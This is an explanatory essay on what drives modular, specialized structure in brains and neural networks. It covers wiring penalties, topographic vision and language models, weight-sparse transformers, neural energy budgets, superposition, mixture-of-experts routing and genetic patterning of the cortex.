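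IAIFI's description of networks whose functional groups lay scattered at random comes from this study by Liu, Khona and colleagues. With the distance penalty, the groups also became compact in space. To check this, the researchers counted isolated units, those with none of their eight neighbors in the same functional group, and compared the count with 10,000 random rearrangements of the units. The networks with L1 or no penalty looked like random arrangements, while the distance-penalized network had significantly fewer isolated units. It also had a second cluster of fairly strong connections at longer distances, probably because some connections ran between modules. On the 20 tasks, it was more accurate than the L1 network for a given amount of wiring, and on a harder set of 84 tasks the two were about equal.

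These networks resemble the first part of the four-unit example. Functional groups formed without a wiring penalty, and the penalty brought them together in space. The groups were identified by how units responded, not by what happened when researchers removed them, so we can't tell from this study whether the penalty also made the groups easier to remove cleanly. Liu, Khona and colleagues suggest that layout may have further consequences, because groups that depend on correlations in the input could disappear when the input changes, whereas a group with strong internal connections could remain available for later tasks. This is a conjecture, since their networks learned all the tasks together rather than one after another.

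### Topographic models of vision and language

Some researchers have given much larger networks a spatial layout without directly penalizing each connection. They encourage nearby units to respond alike, an easier-to-compute substitute for short wiring. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*. They placed the units of each layer on a simulated sheet of cortex and added a spatial loss that is low when nearby units have more strongly correlated responses than distant ones.

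One early layer came to resemble the brain's primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles and the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface. On a measure of this smoothness, networks with the spatial loss scored between 0.64 and 0.83, compared with 0.68 in macaque monkeys and 0.28 to 0.39 in networks without it. A later layer developed patches that preferred categories such as faces or places, similar in number and size to those in the human brain. The model also needed shorter connections between areas, although the loss didn't penalize wiring.

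The spatial loss put similar units together but reduced the number of specialized units in the early layer. In networks trained on the task alone, 35% to 50% of the units in that layer were sharply tuned to an angle, compared with 20% to 31% in networks with the spatial loss. The figure in macaques is 45%. Units didn't need the spatial loss to develop a preference for particular angles, and fewer were sharply tuned when it was used. This is evidence against treating an orderly map as a sign of stronger specialization.

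Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, extended the approach to a transformer. Their model has 12 layers, and each attention or MLP output contains 784 units, which they arranged on a 28-by-28 grid. For each layer, the spatial loss is

$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{d})\right)$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units and $\mathbf{d}$ lists the inverse of the distance between them. If the closest pairs are consistently the most alike, the loss approaches 0. If distance makes no difference, it is 0.5. To save computation, they sampled five small neighborhoods per layer at each step. After training on ten billion tokens of educational web text, the model had clusters of units that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonwords, and smaller clusters that preferred nouns or verbs.

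The spatial term also made the model a slightly worse language model. It raised the validation loss, the average loss on text held back from training, by 0.109, which means the model's probability for the correct next token was about 10% lower on (geometric) average. The model did slightly worse than the ordinary model on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, and matched it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Its layout was more brain-like, but in tests its activity predicted brain activity only as well as the ordinary model's did.

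In *Topoformer*, Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) restricted the connections themselves, so that a unit in each attention layer could combine information only from a local neighborhood on a grid. They used a single attention head so that the map would form within the head. After training, different areas of the grid responded more strongly to different kinds of sentence, such as those about living or nonliving things. But the average activity patterns for contrasting categories were still very similar, far from the clean separation of the toy network.

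Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, applied the spatial pressure to the weights. They arranged a layer's units on a sheet and added a training reward for the sheet resembling a blurred copy of itself, which makes the input weights of neighboring units similar. They used this on image networks and on language models of about 125 million parameters. The smaller of their two language-model training runs matched the ordinary model on BLiMP, and the larger came close.

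| Model and test | Without the spatial pressure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues, image categorization accuracy | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| Rathi and colleagues, validation loss (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| Binhuraib and colleagues, average GLUE score | 76.9 | 75.31 |
| Deb and colleagues, image categorization accuracy | baseline | 3% drop |

Deb and colleagues measured a 6% drop in accuracy with Margalit and colleagues' method and calculated that their own method caused half as large a drop. The results also vary with the strength of the pressure. At the strongest setting, the accuracy of Deb and colleagues' ResNet-18 fell 25% below the baseline.

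They also measured a layer's effective dimensionality, which is the number of independent ways its activity can vary. If activity varies equally in four independent directions, the measure is 4. If its variance is nine times as large in one direction as in each of the other three, the measure is about 1.7. More topographic networks had lower dimensionality, and differences in performance didn't explain this. A spatial pressure during training can therefore make neighboring units more redundant as well as arrange them, so that the network represents fewer independent things.

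Researchers can instead rearrange a standard network after training, moving similar units next to each other, much as A, B, A, B can be reordered into A, A, B, B. Deb and colleagues point out that this gives the network a map but leaves its representations unchanged, so it doesn't lower their dimensionality. A language model rearranged this way might look more like a brain when displayed, but every ablation would have the same effect as before.

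### Length and number are separate costs

Every axon uses resources, and longer ones use more. Brains therefore face pressure to have fewer connections as well as shorter ones, and a penalty on total length combines the two. To study length by itself, Mészáros and colleagues trained spiking networks with 128 hidden units on the spoken-digit task. In some networks, the units had no positions, and each connection could learn its own delay. In others, the units had positions that changed during training, and the delay between two units was the distance between them. Both kinds had a plain L1 penalty. A third version had learned positions and an L1 penalty that rose with distance.

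Plain L1 increased the clustering coefficient more than the distance penalty did. This coefficient measures how often two units connected to the same unit are also connected to each other. It was highest in networks that gave units positions but did not penalize distance. Modularity rose steadily as the distance penalty increased, whereas with plain L1 it peaked and then stopped improving. Wiring was also most efficient with the distance penalty. Penalizing connection strength was thus enough to create tight local groups, but penalizing length was better at dividing the network as a whole.

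Connection length may matter less for how damage affects a network. The researchers also trained networks without any penalty and disabled some of their neurons. Networks with learned positions and networks without positions did not differ significantly in robustness. Cutting the longest connections affected the two kinds differently, which suggested that the spatial networks relied more on local connections.

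In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI directly tested the effect of limiting the number of connections in a transformer. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, their method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps as training proceeds. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder limit allows about one activation in four to be nonzero. Units have no positions, so no connection is penalized for its length.

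To see how the models did particular tasks, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple ones, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could reach a target loss with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on general text. Freezing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

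The transformer circuit that closes quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the point where the string must close. The circuit isn't isolated, since its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Its parts are also many layers apart, which would require long wiring in a brain but requires nothing extra in a transformer.

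The results support the idea that scarce connections can sharpen specialization. They don't show that the circuits for different tasks are mostly separate, since small circuits can still share units. Only some units had the same meaning across all the training data. The tasks were simple, and the researchers chose the three circuits they examined by hand because these looked especially simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

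At a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues also had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. They describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient and unlikely to reach the capabilities of the best AI systems. Ordinary dense training therefore has a strong practical advantage, even though it produces circuits that are harder to separate.

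Dense models may still use methods similar to those of sparse models. One sparse model determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and it did. Longer lists also made dense models of similar ability fail. This suggests, without proving it, that a similar computation exists in both and that sparsity mainly makes it easier to isolate. That would fit the earlier possibility that limiting connections strengthens a separation the tasks already encourage. Brains have limited connections because every axon takes up space and energy, but a standard transformer has no such limit.

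### Distance in a transformer

Transformers also run on physical machines. Moving numbers around a chip takes time and energy, and moving them between chips takes more. Large models are often too big for one chip, so some of their neurons are much farther apart than others. But the training loss doesn't include the time or energy spent moving numbers. If engineers moved a neuron's weights to another chip, the model's output would be the same, and backpropagation would calculate the same corrections. Training might take longer, but no weight would change to shorten the distance.

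Hardware constraints influence transformers through the people who design them. Engineers prefer layers that run efficiently on their chips, and they sometimes save computation by restricting which parts of a model process a given token. A division they build in for this reason is architectural modularity in Ngo's terms. It doesn't create pressure for neurons inside an ordinary layer to form their own groups.

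The transformer's design also makes distance irrelevant to communication between layers. Through the residual stream, a neuron in layer 40 can read layer 3's output as easily as a neuron in layer 4 can. In standard attention, a head can likewise take information from the previous token or from one thousands of tokens earlier, and the loss has no penalty for distance. The stream's limited width restricts how much information it can carry at once, but this limit applies equally to information from near and far.

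Depth is the only thing in a transformer that resembles physical position. Layers run in a fixed order, so a neuron can use only what earlier layers have written, and a step that needs another step's result must usually happen deeper in the model. This can give a model some organization from early to late layers, like the two stages in the circuit for quotation marks. Within a layer, however, no neuron is closer to some neurons than to others.

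Adding a spatial layout to a transformer shows how freely information passes between layers. Rathi and colleagues had to give each layer its own random assignment of units to grid positions, because when every layer used the same assignment, the model lowered its spatial loss by passing a single spatial pattern through the whole network. They also applied the spatial loss to each layer's output before it entered the residual stream, so the grid organizes what a layer produces but does not limit which parts of the stream the next layer can read.

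Ordinary training often does penalize connections, in proportion to the squares of their weights. This penalty ignores length and doesn't favor having fewer connections. One connection of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two connections of strength 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. If both options carry the same signal, the penalty favors the two weaker connections. An L1 penalty would be 1 in either case. A brain using two connections instead of one would have to grow and maintain a second axon.

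## Energy budgets and the cost of activity

The brain uses 20% of the body's energy, though *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* gives its share of body mass in mammals as only about 2%. Much of that energy goes to moving ions. A neuron keeps far more sodium outside its membrane than inside. Each spike lets some sodium in, and the currents it triggers in receiving neurons let sodium into those cells too. Pumps in the membrane then push the sodium back out, using ATP, the cell's fuel.

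David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up the best-known energy budget in 2001. For rat cortex with an average firing rate of four spikes per second, they assigned 47% of signaling energy to spikes, 34% to currents in the receiving neurons, 13% to maintaining the resting voltage and 6% to handling transmitter and calcium, according to *Synapses*. Later work reduced the share for spikes. Attwell and Laughlin had extrapolated from the giant axons of squid, but mammalian axons waste less sodium because the openings of their sodium and potassium channels overlap less. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* describes measurements that found sodium entry during a spike to be only 25% above the theoretical minimum. The same review suggests that budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, the packets in which a neuron stores its transmitter. A revised budget by Howarth and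 colleagues, cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, gives spikes about 20% and effects in the receiving neurons about 50%, excluding the cell's general upkeep.

Estimates of the energy a single spike uses differ much more. Howarth's group estimated about 120 million ATP molecules, while Peter Lennie had calculated 2.4 billion in 2003, the figure given in *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System*. Species may explain part of the twentyfold gap, since Lennie's calculation was for human cortex and Howarth's used data from rodents, whose neurons are smaller.

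On Howarth's numbers, a neuron in gray matter uses about 2.2 billion ATP molecules per second in total. Even at the lower figure for energy per spike, firing 40 times per second would use 4.8 billion, more than twice that amount. Some neurons can therefore fire at this rate only if most others are nearly silent. The brain also has little room to raise its total energy use. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that energy use per neuron is roughly constant across species and suggests that it may be close to its limit. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that at most 15% of neurons should be active at once, and Lennie thought the share that could be substantially active might be below 1%.

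But a limit on how many neurons fire doesn't by itself tell us whether each has its own job. Suppose a brain area must signal which of 100 situations it is in. It could use 100 neurons, one per situation, and fire one at a time, or it could use 15 neurons and fire a different pair for each situation, since 15 neurons form 105 pairs. If firing a neuron takes 1 unit of energy and keeping each neuron alive takes $r$, dedicated neurons use $1 + 100r$ and pairs use $2 + 15r$. Dedicated neurons use less energy only if $r$ is below 1/85 (about 0.012). Attwell and Laughlin concluded that energy limits favor distributed codes, in which several neurons jointly represent each thing.

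### The cost of a baseline

That ingredient is the baseline that neurons need because firing rates can't be negative, which Whittington and Dorrell's account of rotation already used. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved the result for variables that are statistically independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, then worked out the condition for any dataset. Their model has a vector of variables $s$, such as an animal's position and its distance from food, and a vector of firing rates $z$:

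$$z = W_{\text{in}} s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0$$

The matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ hold the incoming and outgoing weights, and the vectors $b$ are constant offsets. The second equation requires that later neurons can recover every variable exactly from the rates. Among all the codes that satisfy these conditions, the best one minimizes

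$$\langle \lVert z \rVert^2 \rangle + \lambda \left( \lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 \right)$$

which is the average squared activity plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the weight term, a network could shrink its firing rates towards zero and make up for it with enormous outgoing weights.

A penalty on weights does not favor dedicated neurons over mixed ones. Each variable has a pattern across the population, which lists how strongly each neuron responds to it. If two patterns of length 1 are at right angles, the outgoing weights needed to recover the variables have a total squared size of 2. If the patterns are 60 degrees apart, the weights must also cancel the overlap, and the total rises to about 2.67. The penalty therefore favors distinct patterns. Dedicated neurons always give patterns at right angles, but so do many mixed codes,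 such as one neuron for $s_1 + s_2$ and another for $s_1 - s_2$.

Activity decides the matter. Take a mixed neuron with rate $z = s_1 + s_2 + b$, where the variables are uncorrelated and average zero. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean, so

$$\langle z^2 \rangle = \mathrm{Var}(s_1) + \mathrm{Var}(s_2) + b^2$$

Now split this neuron into two dedicated ones with rates $s_1 + b_1$ and $s_2 + b_2$. Their combined cost is $\mathrm{Var}(s_1) + b_1^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s_2) + b_2^2$. The variances cancel, and mixing is cheaper only if

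$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

Each $b$ is the smallest baseline that keeps the neuron's rate from going below zero. Suppose both variables range from −1 to 1. Each dedicated neuron needs a baseline of 1, so the pair uses $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ units of energy. If both variables sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2 and uses $2^2 = 4$ units. But if the data contain no cases in which both variables are very low, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2. It then uses $1.2^2 = 1.44$ units, less than the dedicated pair.

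Later neurons can't recover the values of both variables from one mixed neuron, so a real code needs other neurons that mix the variables differently. The inequality describes the effect of splitting one mixed neuron in a larger population while keeping the overall strength of each variable's pattern the same. If splitting saves energy for every possible mixture, the best code has no mixed neurons.

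### The shape of the data

For two variables with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the full condition is that dedicated neurons are best if

$$\left(\min\,[w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2]\right)^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 \langle s_1 s_2 \rangle > (w_1 \min s_1)^2 + (w_2 \min s_2)^2$$

holds for every pair of nonzero weights. The variables still average zero, and we flip their signs where necessary so that neither minimum is farther from zero than the maximum. The term $\langle s_1 s_2 \rangle$ is new and accounts for correlation. If the variables tend to be high together, a neuron that adds them has larger swings and uses more energy. The constant $\lambda$ doesn't appear, so the answer is the same however heavily we penalize weights.

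Dorrell and colleagues also give a geometrical version. The best code has only dedicated neurons if an ellipse, whose shape depends on the variables' minima and correlations, fits inside a rubber band stretched around all the data points. For two uncorrelated variables between −1 and 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside a full square of data. If we cut all four corners off the square so that $|s_1| + |s_2|$ never exceeds 1.2, the cut edges lie only 0.85 from the center, so the circle sticks out and some neurons should mix the two variables. This happens when the limit is below about 1.41.

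The simplest sufficient condition is a rectangular range, in which every pair of variables can take its extreme values in every combination. The variables may be strongly correlated, and some combinations may be rare, as long as they all occur. Earlier theory required the variables to be independent, a much stronger condition that real tasks seldom meet.

This distinction explains a puzzle about grid cells. In one experiment on rewarded locations, the grid pattern rotated but the cells still coded only for space. In another, the pattern warped towards the rewards. Rewards were more likely in some places than others in both experiments, so position and reward were never independent. But in the first, the animals also spent periods foraging for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward was possible. In the second, reward positions stayed fixed for the day. Dorrell's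 group trained recurrent networks to report both their position and their distance from a reward, and varied the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards. The networks had separate cells for space and reward unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case the neurons mixed the two.

The theory's reliance on extreme cases is also a weakness, because it assumes that the network reproduces even the rarest combination exactly. Dorrell's group tested a square of four data points, one of which appeared 1% of the time. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network learned dedicated neurons. With a lighter penalty, it mixed the variables, which saved energy but produced an error on the rare point. Natural data contain many rare combinations, and no real network reproduces all of them, so the range of combinations that shapes what a network learns may be less rectangular than the range in the full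 dataset.

### Networks with and without the constraints

To test their theory, Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks on inputs that mixed six independent variables. With nonnegative activity and penalties on activity and weights, each hidden neuron responded to one variable. When they removed any one of these three constraints, the networks had neurons that responded to more than one variable. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activity didn't produce specialized neurons either, which suggests that having few active neurons is different from having specialized ones.

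In deeper networks whose inputs were a nonlinear function of the variables, only the later layers separated the variables. The early layers stayed mixed because they have to undo the nonlinear function, and their activity isn't yet a simple function of any one variable. In a model of navigation, networks restricted to nonnegative activity developed one group of cells for position and another for nearby objects, provided the objects moved between tasks. Without that restriction, all the cells formed a single mixed group.

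Dorrell's group used a task modeled on the division of the visual system into a stream for what an object is and another for where it is. Each image had 81 pixels, arranged as nine regions of nine positions, with one pixel lit. The network had 25 hidden neurons and had to report the lit pixel's region and its position within that region. With nonnegative activity and the two energy penalties, the neurons split into one population for region and another for position. Networks without these constraints also learned the task almost perfectly, but their neurons responded to both region and position. Here the constraints changed how the network represented the answer, but it could learn the task without them.

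The researchers then removed some of the 81 combinations from the training data. Removing more than one example from one corner of the range, where both variables were at an extreme, made neurons mix the two variables. Removing examples along the diagonals did not, even in the most extreme case, where one example was missing from each corner. Duplicating examples to correlate the variables had much less effect than removing corner examples when both methods made the variables equally dependent.

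These experiments show that energy and nonnegativity together can be necessary for dedicated neurons in small networks with a few clearly defined variables. Neurons that look mixed are weaker evidence that a network lacks dedicated neurons than they seem. Dorrell's group trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed just one of them. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the neurons tracking the third as mixed.

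### A correction to the proof

Whittington's group has since corrected one of the theorems in the 2022 paper, after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error. The proof works only if each neuron's rate is a linear function of the variables, as in the equations above. A brain can use less energy by replacing one neuron that has a baseline of 1 with two neurons, one that fires when the variable is positive and one that fires when it is negative. Each is silent half the time and needs no baseline.

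The correction includes a counterexample built from such pairs. Two independent variables are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the squared outgoing weights must total 4. The best linear code uses 4/3 units of energy. Four neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ use only 2/3, the minimum for any nonnegative code, even though each neuron mixes the two variables.

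Four dedicated neurons, carrying the positive and negative parts of $s_1$ and $s_2$ separately, would also use 2/3. So once neurons can work in pairs, mixing and dedication use the same energy in this example. The simulations with nonlinear networks still count as evidence, since dedicated neurons appeared in many of them, but a general proof no longer supports them. Dorrell's condition applies to linear codes too.

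### Noise that grows with activity

Energy isn't the only reason a brain might avoid unnecessary activity. The firing of real neurons is noisy, and the variance of the noise tends to grow with the firing rate. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, added such noise to artificial networks. The networks had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, and each output was a nonlinear function of just one input. The noise in a unit with activity $h$ had variance

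$$\sigma^2 |h|^{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the noise is the same size regardless of the unit's activity. At $\alpha = 1$ it grows with activity as in a Poisson process, a common model of spiking, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is proportional to the activity.

The networks solved the task with mixed connections when there was no noise or when $\alpha$ was 0. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, the connections separated into four channels, one from each input to its output. The networks were then structurally modular, and also functionally specialized, because each channel served only one output. More noise sharpened the division but made the networks less accurate.

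Noise in a unit with activity $h$ and outgoing weight $w$ adds an average squared error of $\sigma^2 w^2 |h|^{\alpha}$ to the next layer. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, a unit at activity 2 adds 0.04 if $\alpha = 2$, and a unit at activity 0.5 adds 0.0025. Under constant noise ($\alpha = 0$), both add 0.01. The network can reduce the error from activity-dependent noise by keeping activity low wherever outgoing weights are strong. Constant noise is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights, which is the same for a mixed code and a rotated version with dedicated neurons.

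Qian and colleagues turned the noise into an ordinary penalty, the sum over connections of $w^2 h^2$, and got the same four channels without randomness in training. They also compared it with other penalties. The table compares their results with usual practice in training a transformer.

| Pressure during training | Result in the four-channel task | In a typical large transformer |
|---|---|---|
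| Penalty on squared weights | Mixed connections | Common, as weight decay |
| Penalty on squared activity | Separate channels, but some units stopped responding altogether | Rare |
| Penalty on weights times activity | Separate channels | Rare |
| Dropout, which silences random units (5% here) | Separate channels | Often absent from recent models |

Dropout counts as a form of noise because silencing a unit creates an error as large as the unit's activity. The separation also depended on the activation function, and was less clean for units whose output levels off at high input, such as tanh and sigmoid units, than for units whose output keeps rising.

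The method needs a great deal of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples that differ only slightly, so that a change in the output can be traced to one input. The number of examples needed to cover the space at that density is roughly proportional to $D m^D$, where $D$ is the number of separate task dimensions and $m$ is the number of examples needed along one of them. With $m = 10$, that gives 200 for two dimensions, 40,000 for four and 800 million for eight. In the simulations, the amount of data needed for modules to appear did grow exponentially with $D$. A learner designed in advance to treat the task as separate parts could learn it from about $m$ examples, however many dimensions there were.

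So noise or an energy penalty can lead a network to a modular solution but doesn't make it quick to find. Qian's group points out that brains often become modular early, guided by processes that evolved over a much longer time, and that the benefits may come mainly when an already modular network learns something new. A language model sees trillions of words, which helps, but its text has far more than eight dimensions and rarely presents subjects in every combination.

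### What a transformer lacks

Dorrell's group names weight decay and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, as the machine-learning counterparts of a weight penalty and nonnegative rates. Both matches are only approximate in a transformer. Many designs use smoother activation functions that dip slightly below zero, or gated ones whose output can be strongly negative, and the numbers in the residual stream can have either sign. Transformers do use weight decay, but both the theory and the experiments suggest that weight decay by itself can't favor dedicated neurons.

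Whittington's group remarks that machine-learning researchers seldom penalize activations. The hardware doesn't penalize them indirectly either, because a chip that multiplies a layer's matrices normally does the same work whether a neuron's activation is 0 or 50. The brain's energy budget may be one cause of its specialized neurons, but ordinary training has no direct equivalent, so this cause can't account for the separate sets of neurons that Han and colleagues report.

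### Width and superposition

A transformer does have limited width, meaning the number of dimensions in the residual stream and the number of neurons in each layer. Making a layer wider requires more parameters and more computation for every token, even where the extra neurons don't help. Text involves an enormous number of distinct features, from chemical names to sarcasm, but only a few matter at any point. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their codes overlap, which researchers call superposition.

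For example, suppose a network has only one number, $h$, to represent two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It could store only $x_1$ and always guess the average for $x_2$, which gives a mean squared error of $p(1-p)$. Or it could store both as $h = x_1 - x_2$, reading a positive value as $x_1$ and a negative value as $x_2$. This is exact unless both features are present, when they cancel and the network misses both, so the error is $2p^2$.

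If each feature is present 5% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.005, against 0.0475 for storing one feature. If each is present half the time, sharing gives 0.5 against 0.25. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found the same pattern in small trained networks (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). The networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when features were common, and more when features were rare.

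In the same example, a brain neuron would have to carry $1 + x_1 - x_2$, because it can't fire at a negative rate. At $p = 0.05$ its average squared activity is about 1.1, since it fires at the baseline nearly all the time. Two dedicated neurons would total 0.1, about eleven times less. Dedicated neurons are therefore better when energy limits activity and neurons are plentiful, while one shared neuron is better when neurons are scarce and activity is not limited. The transformer is nearer to the second situation, so its limited width favors shared neurons.

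Superposition also affects functional specialization. When two features share neurons, the damage depends on how often they occur together, and there is none if they never do. Features from unrelated subjects, such as a cooking term and a programming command, are therefore among the least harmful to combine. Disabling a neuron that carries both in order to remove one would harm the other. Groups of neurons can still specialize if the features they share mostly serve the same ability, but scarce width does not particularly favor this.

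### A budget on active parameters

The mixture-of-experts layer is the closest thing in current models to a limit on how much of the network is active at once. It replaces one large MLP with several small parallel ones, called experts. A small set of weights called the router scores the experts for each token and chooses which ones process it. In Mistral AI's Mixtral, each layer has eight experts and every token goes to two of them, so about 13 billion of the model's roughly 47 billion parameters are used for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses a smaller share, about 37 billion of 671 billion, or 5.5%.

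Like a brain, a mixture-of-experts model has far more capacity than it uses at any moment. But its budget fixes the number of active experts in advance, regardless of how strongly their neurons respond. Inside a chosen expert, activity is as unconstrained as in an ordinary layer, and the pressure towards superposition remains. There is no baseline to save, so the argument for dedicated neurons doesn't carry over.

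The budget could still produce specialized experts, since two experts suited to a token process it better than two chosen at random. But developers usually also train the router to spread tokens evenly, which works against specialization. They do this because idle experts waste memory and overloaded ones cause delays. With eight experts and two chosen per token, each expert must handle about a quarter of all tokens, so an expert in a subject that makes up 1% of the text must also handle many other tokens. Using many small experts allows narrower specialization. Each of the 256 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer handles about 3% of tokens on average.

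It matters for Ngo's argument whether the router divides tokens by subject or by surface features, such as which word or punctuation mark a token is. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues compared the routing of different kinds of document and found no obvious division by topic. The router sent tokens from physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts to the experts in very similar proportions. It did respond to form, and tended to send indentation in computer code, for example, to the same experts. The same year, Xue and colleagues similarly found that routing in their OpenMoE models depended mostly on the identity of the token and was largely fixed early in training.

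Routing seems to depend more on meaning in larger models. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of sentences that used the same word in either the same sense or different senses. A token such as "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and one about loans, so the word itself can't account for a difference in routing. They found that the overlap between the chosen experts depended on meaning, and this also held when they kept the sentence fixed and replaced the word with a similar or dissimilar one.

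Their result shows that context influences the router, but not that any expert specializes in a subject. An expert could receive "bank" in its financial sense along with thousands of unrelated tokens. Researchers would have to disable the expert and compare the damage across subjects to find out whether it matters for finance in particular. A limit on active parameters does not by itself produce the removable parts Ngo hoped for, unless developers assign experts to subjects.

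## Genetic scaffolds and built-in structure

Part of the brain's organization exists before a person has had much chance to learn. Genes guide the growth of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and direct long bundles of axons to their targets. If genes also determined which tissue will handle faces or language, the brain's specialized parts would be weak evidence about a network that starts from random weights.

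The genome is too small to specify every synapse in the brain individually. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or 2 bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Recording which of roughly 86 billion neurons each synapse connects to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 3.6 quadrillion bits in all, which is 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

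A plan of regions would be far shorter than a list of synapses. Suppose the cortex has 200 areas, and the genome uses 10 bits to record the strength of each connection from one area to another. That takes about 400,000 bits, less than 0.01% of the genome. So the genome is too small to list every synapse, but it could hold a detailed plan of which area connects to which. The code that defines a transformer is also tiny compared with the trained model, but it gives every layer the same design, whereas genes make one part of the cortex different from another.

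Genes set the layout of the cortex mostly through chemical gradients. Signaling molecules spread from the edges of the embryonic cortex, and certain genes become more active towards one end than the other. Emx2, for example, is more active towards the back. In 2000, Dennis O'Leary's group showed that in mice without Emx2, the visual areas at the back were smaller than normal and the areas at the front were larger. A year later, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of one signaling protein, FGF8, at the back of the embryonic mouse cortex. Some of the mice grew a partial second copy of the area that represents the whiskers.

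Genes also determine the cell types in the cortex and provide the chemical cues that growing axons follow. Signals from the eyes and ears pass through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Axons from the visual part grow to the back of the cortex and axons from the auditory part grow to the side, so visual and auditory signals enter the cortex in different places.

### Specified in advance or shaped by input

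Neuroscientists disagreed for years about how much of an area's character comes from its own cells. In 1988, Pasko Rakic proposed that cortical cells inherit an area identity from the place where they are born, an idea known as the protomap. O'Leary argued the following year that young cortex is nearly uniform and that axons arriving from the thalamus make its areas different. The gradient experiments support Rakic, since the borders moved when researchers changed the genes. Other experiments support O'Leary, including one from 1991 in which his group moved pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats. The pieces developed the barrel-shaped clusters of cells that normally represent whiskers.

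The best-known test changed the input and left the tissue in place. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that axons from the eye grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000, the group reported that neurons there had become selective for edges at particular angles, with tuning about as sharp as in normal visual cortex. Neurons with similar preferences formed clusters, but the map of preferred angles was less orderly. The ferrets could also use this cortex to see. When a light appeared in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, they gave the response they had learned for lights, not the one for sounds, though their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal. Input determined much of what the tissue did, but the messier map suggests that auditory cortex isn't fully interchangeable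 with visual cortex.

Some brain organization appears too early to come from experience. The primary visual cortex develops its basic maps without normal visual experience, but genes may not need to specify those maps directly. Ringach (2007), in *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex*, proposed that they follow from the layout of the retina's output cells and a simple statistical rule for wiring the thalamus to the cortex. His model accounts for several experimental findings, but he offered it as a hypothesis. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study by researchers in Minnesota and Frankfurt, which found that developing cortex can turn disorganized input into highly organized activity by itself. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that brain scans of newborns already show a hierarchy of visual areas. An area could therefore be organized at birth without a gene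 for each of its features.

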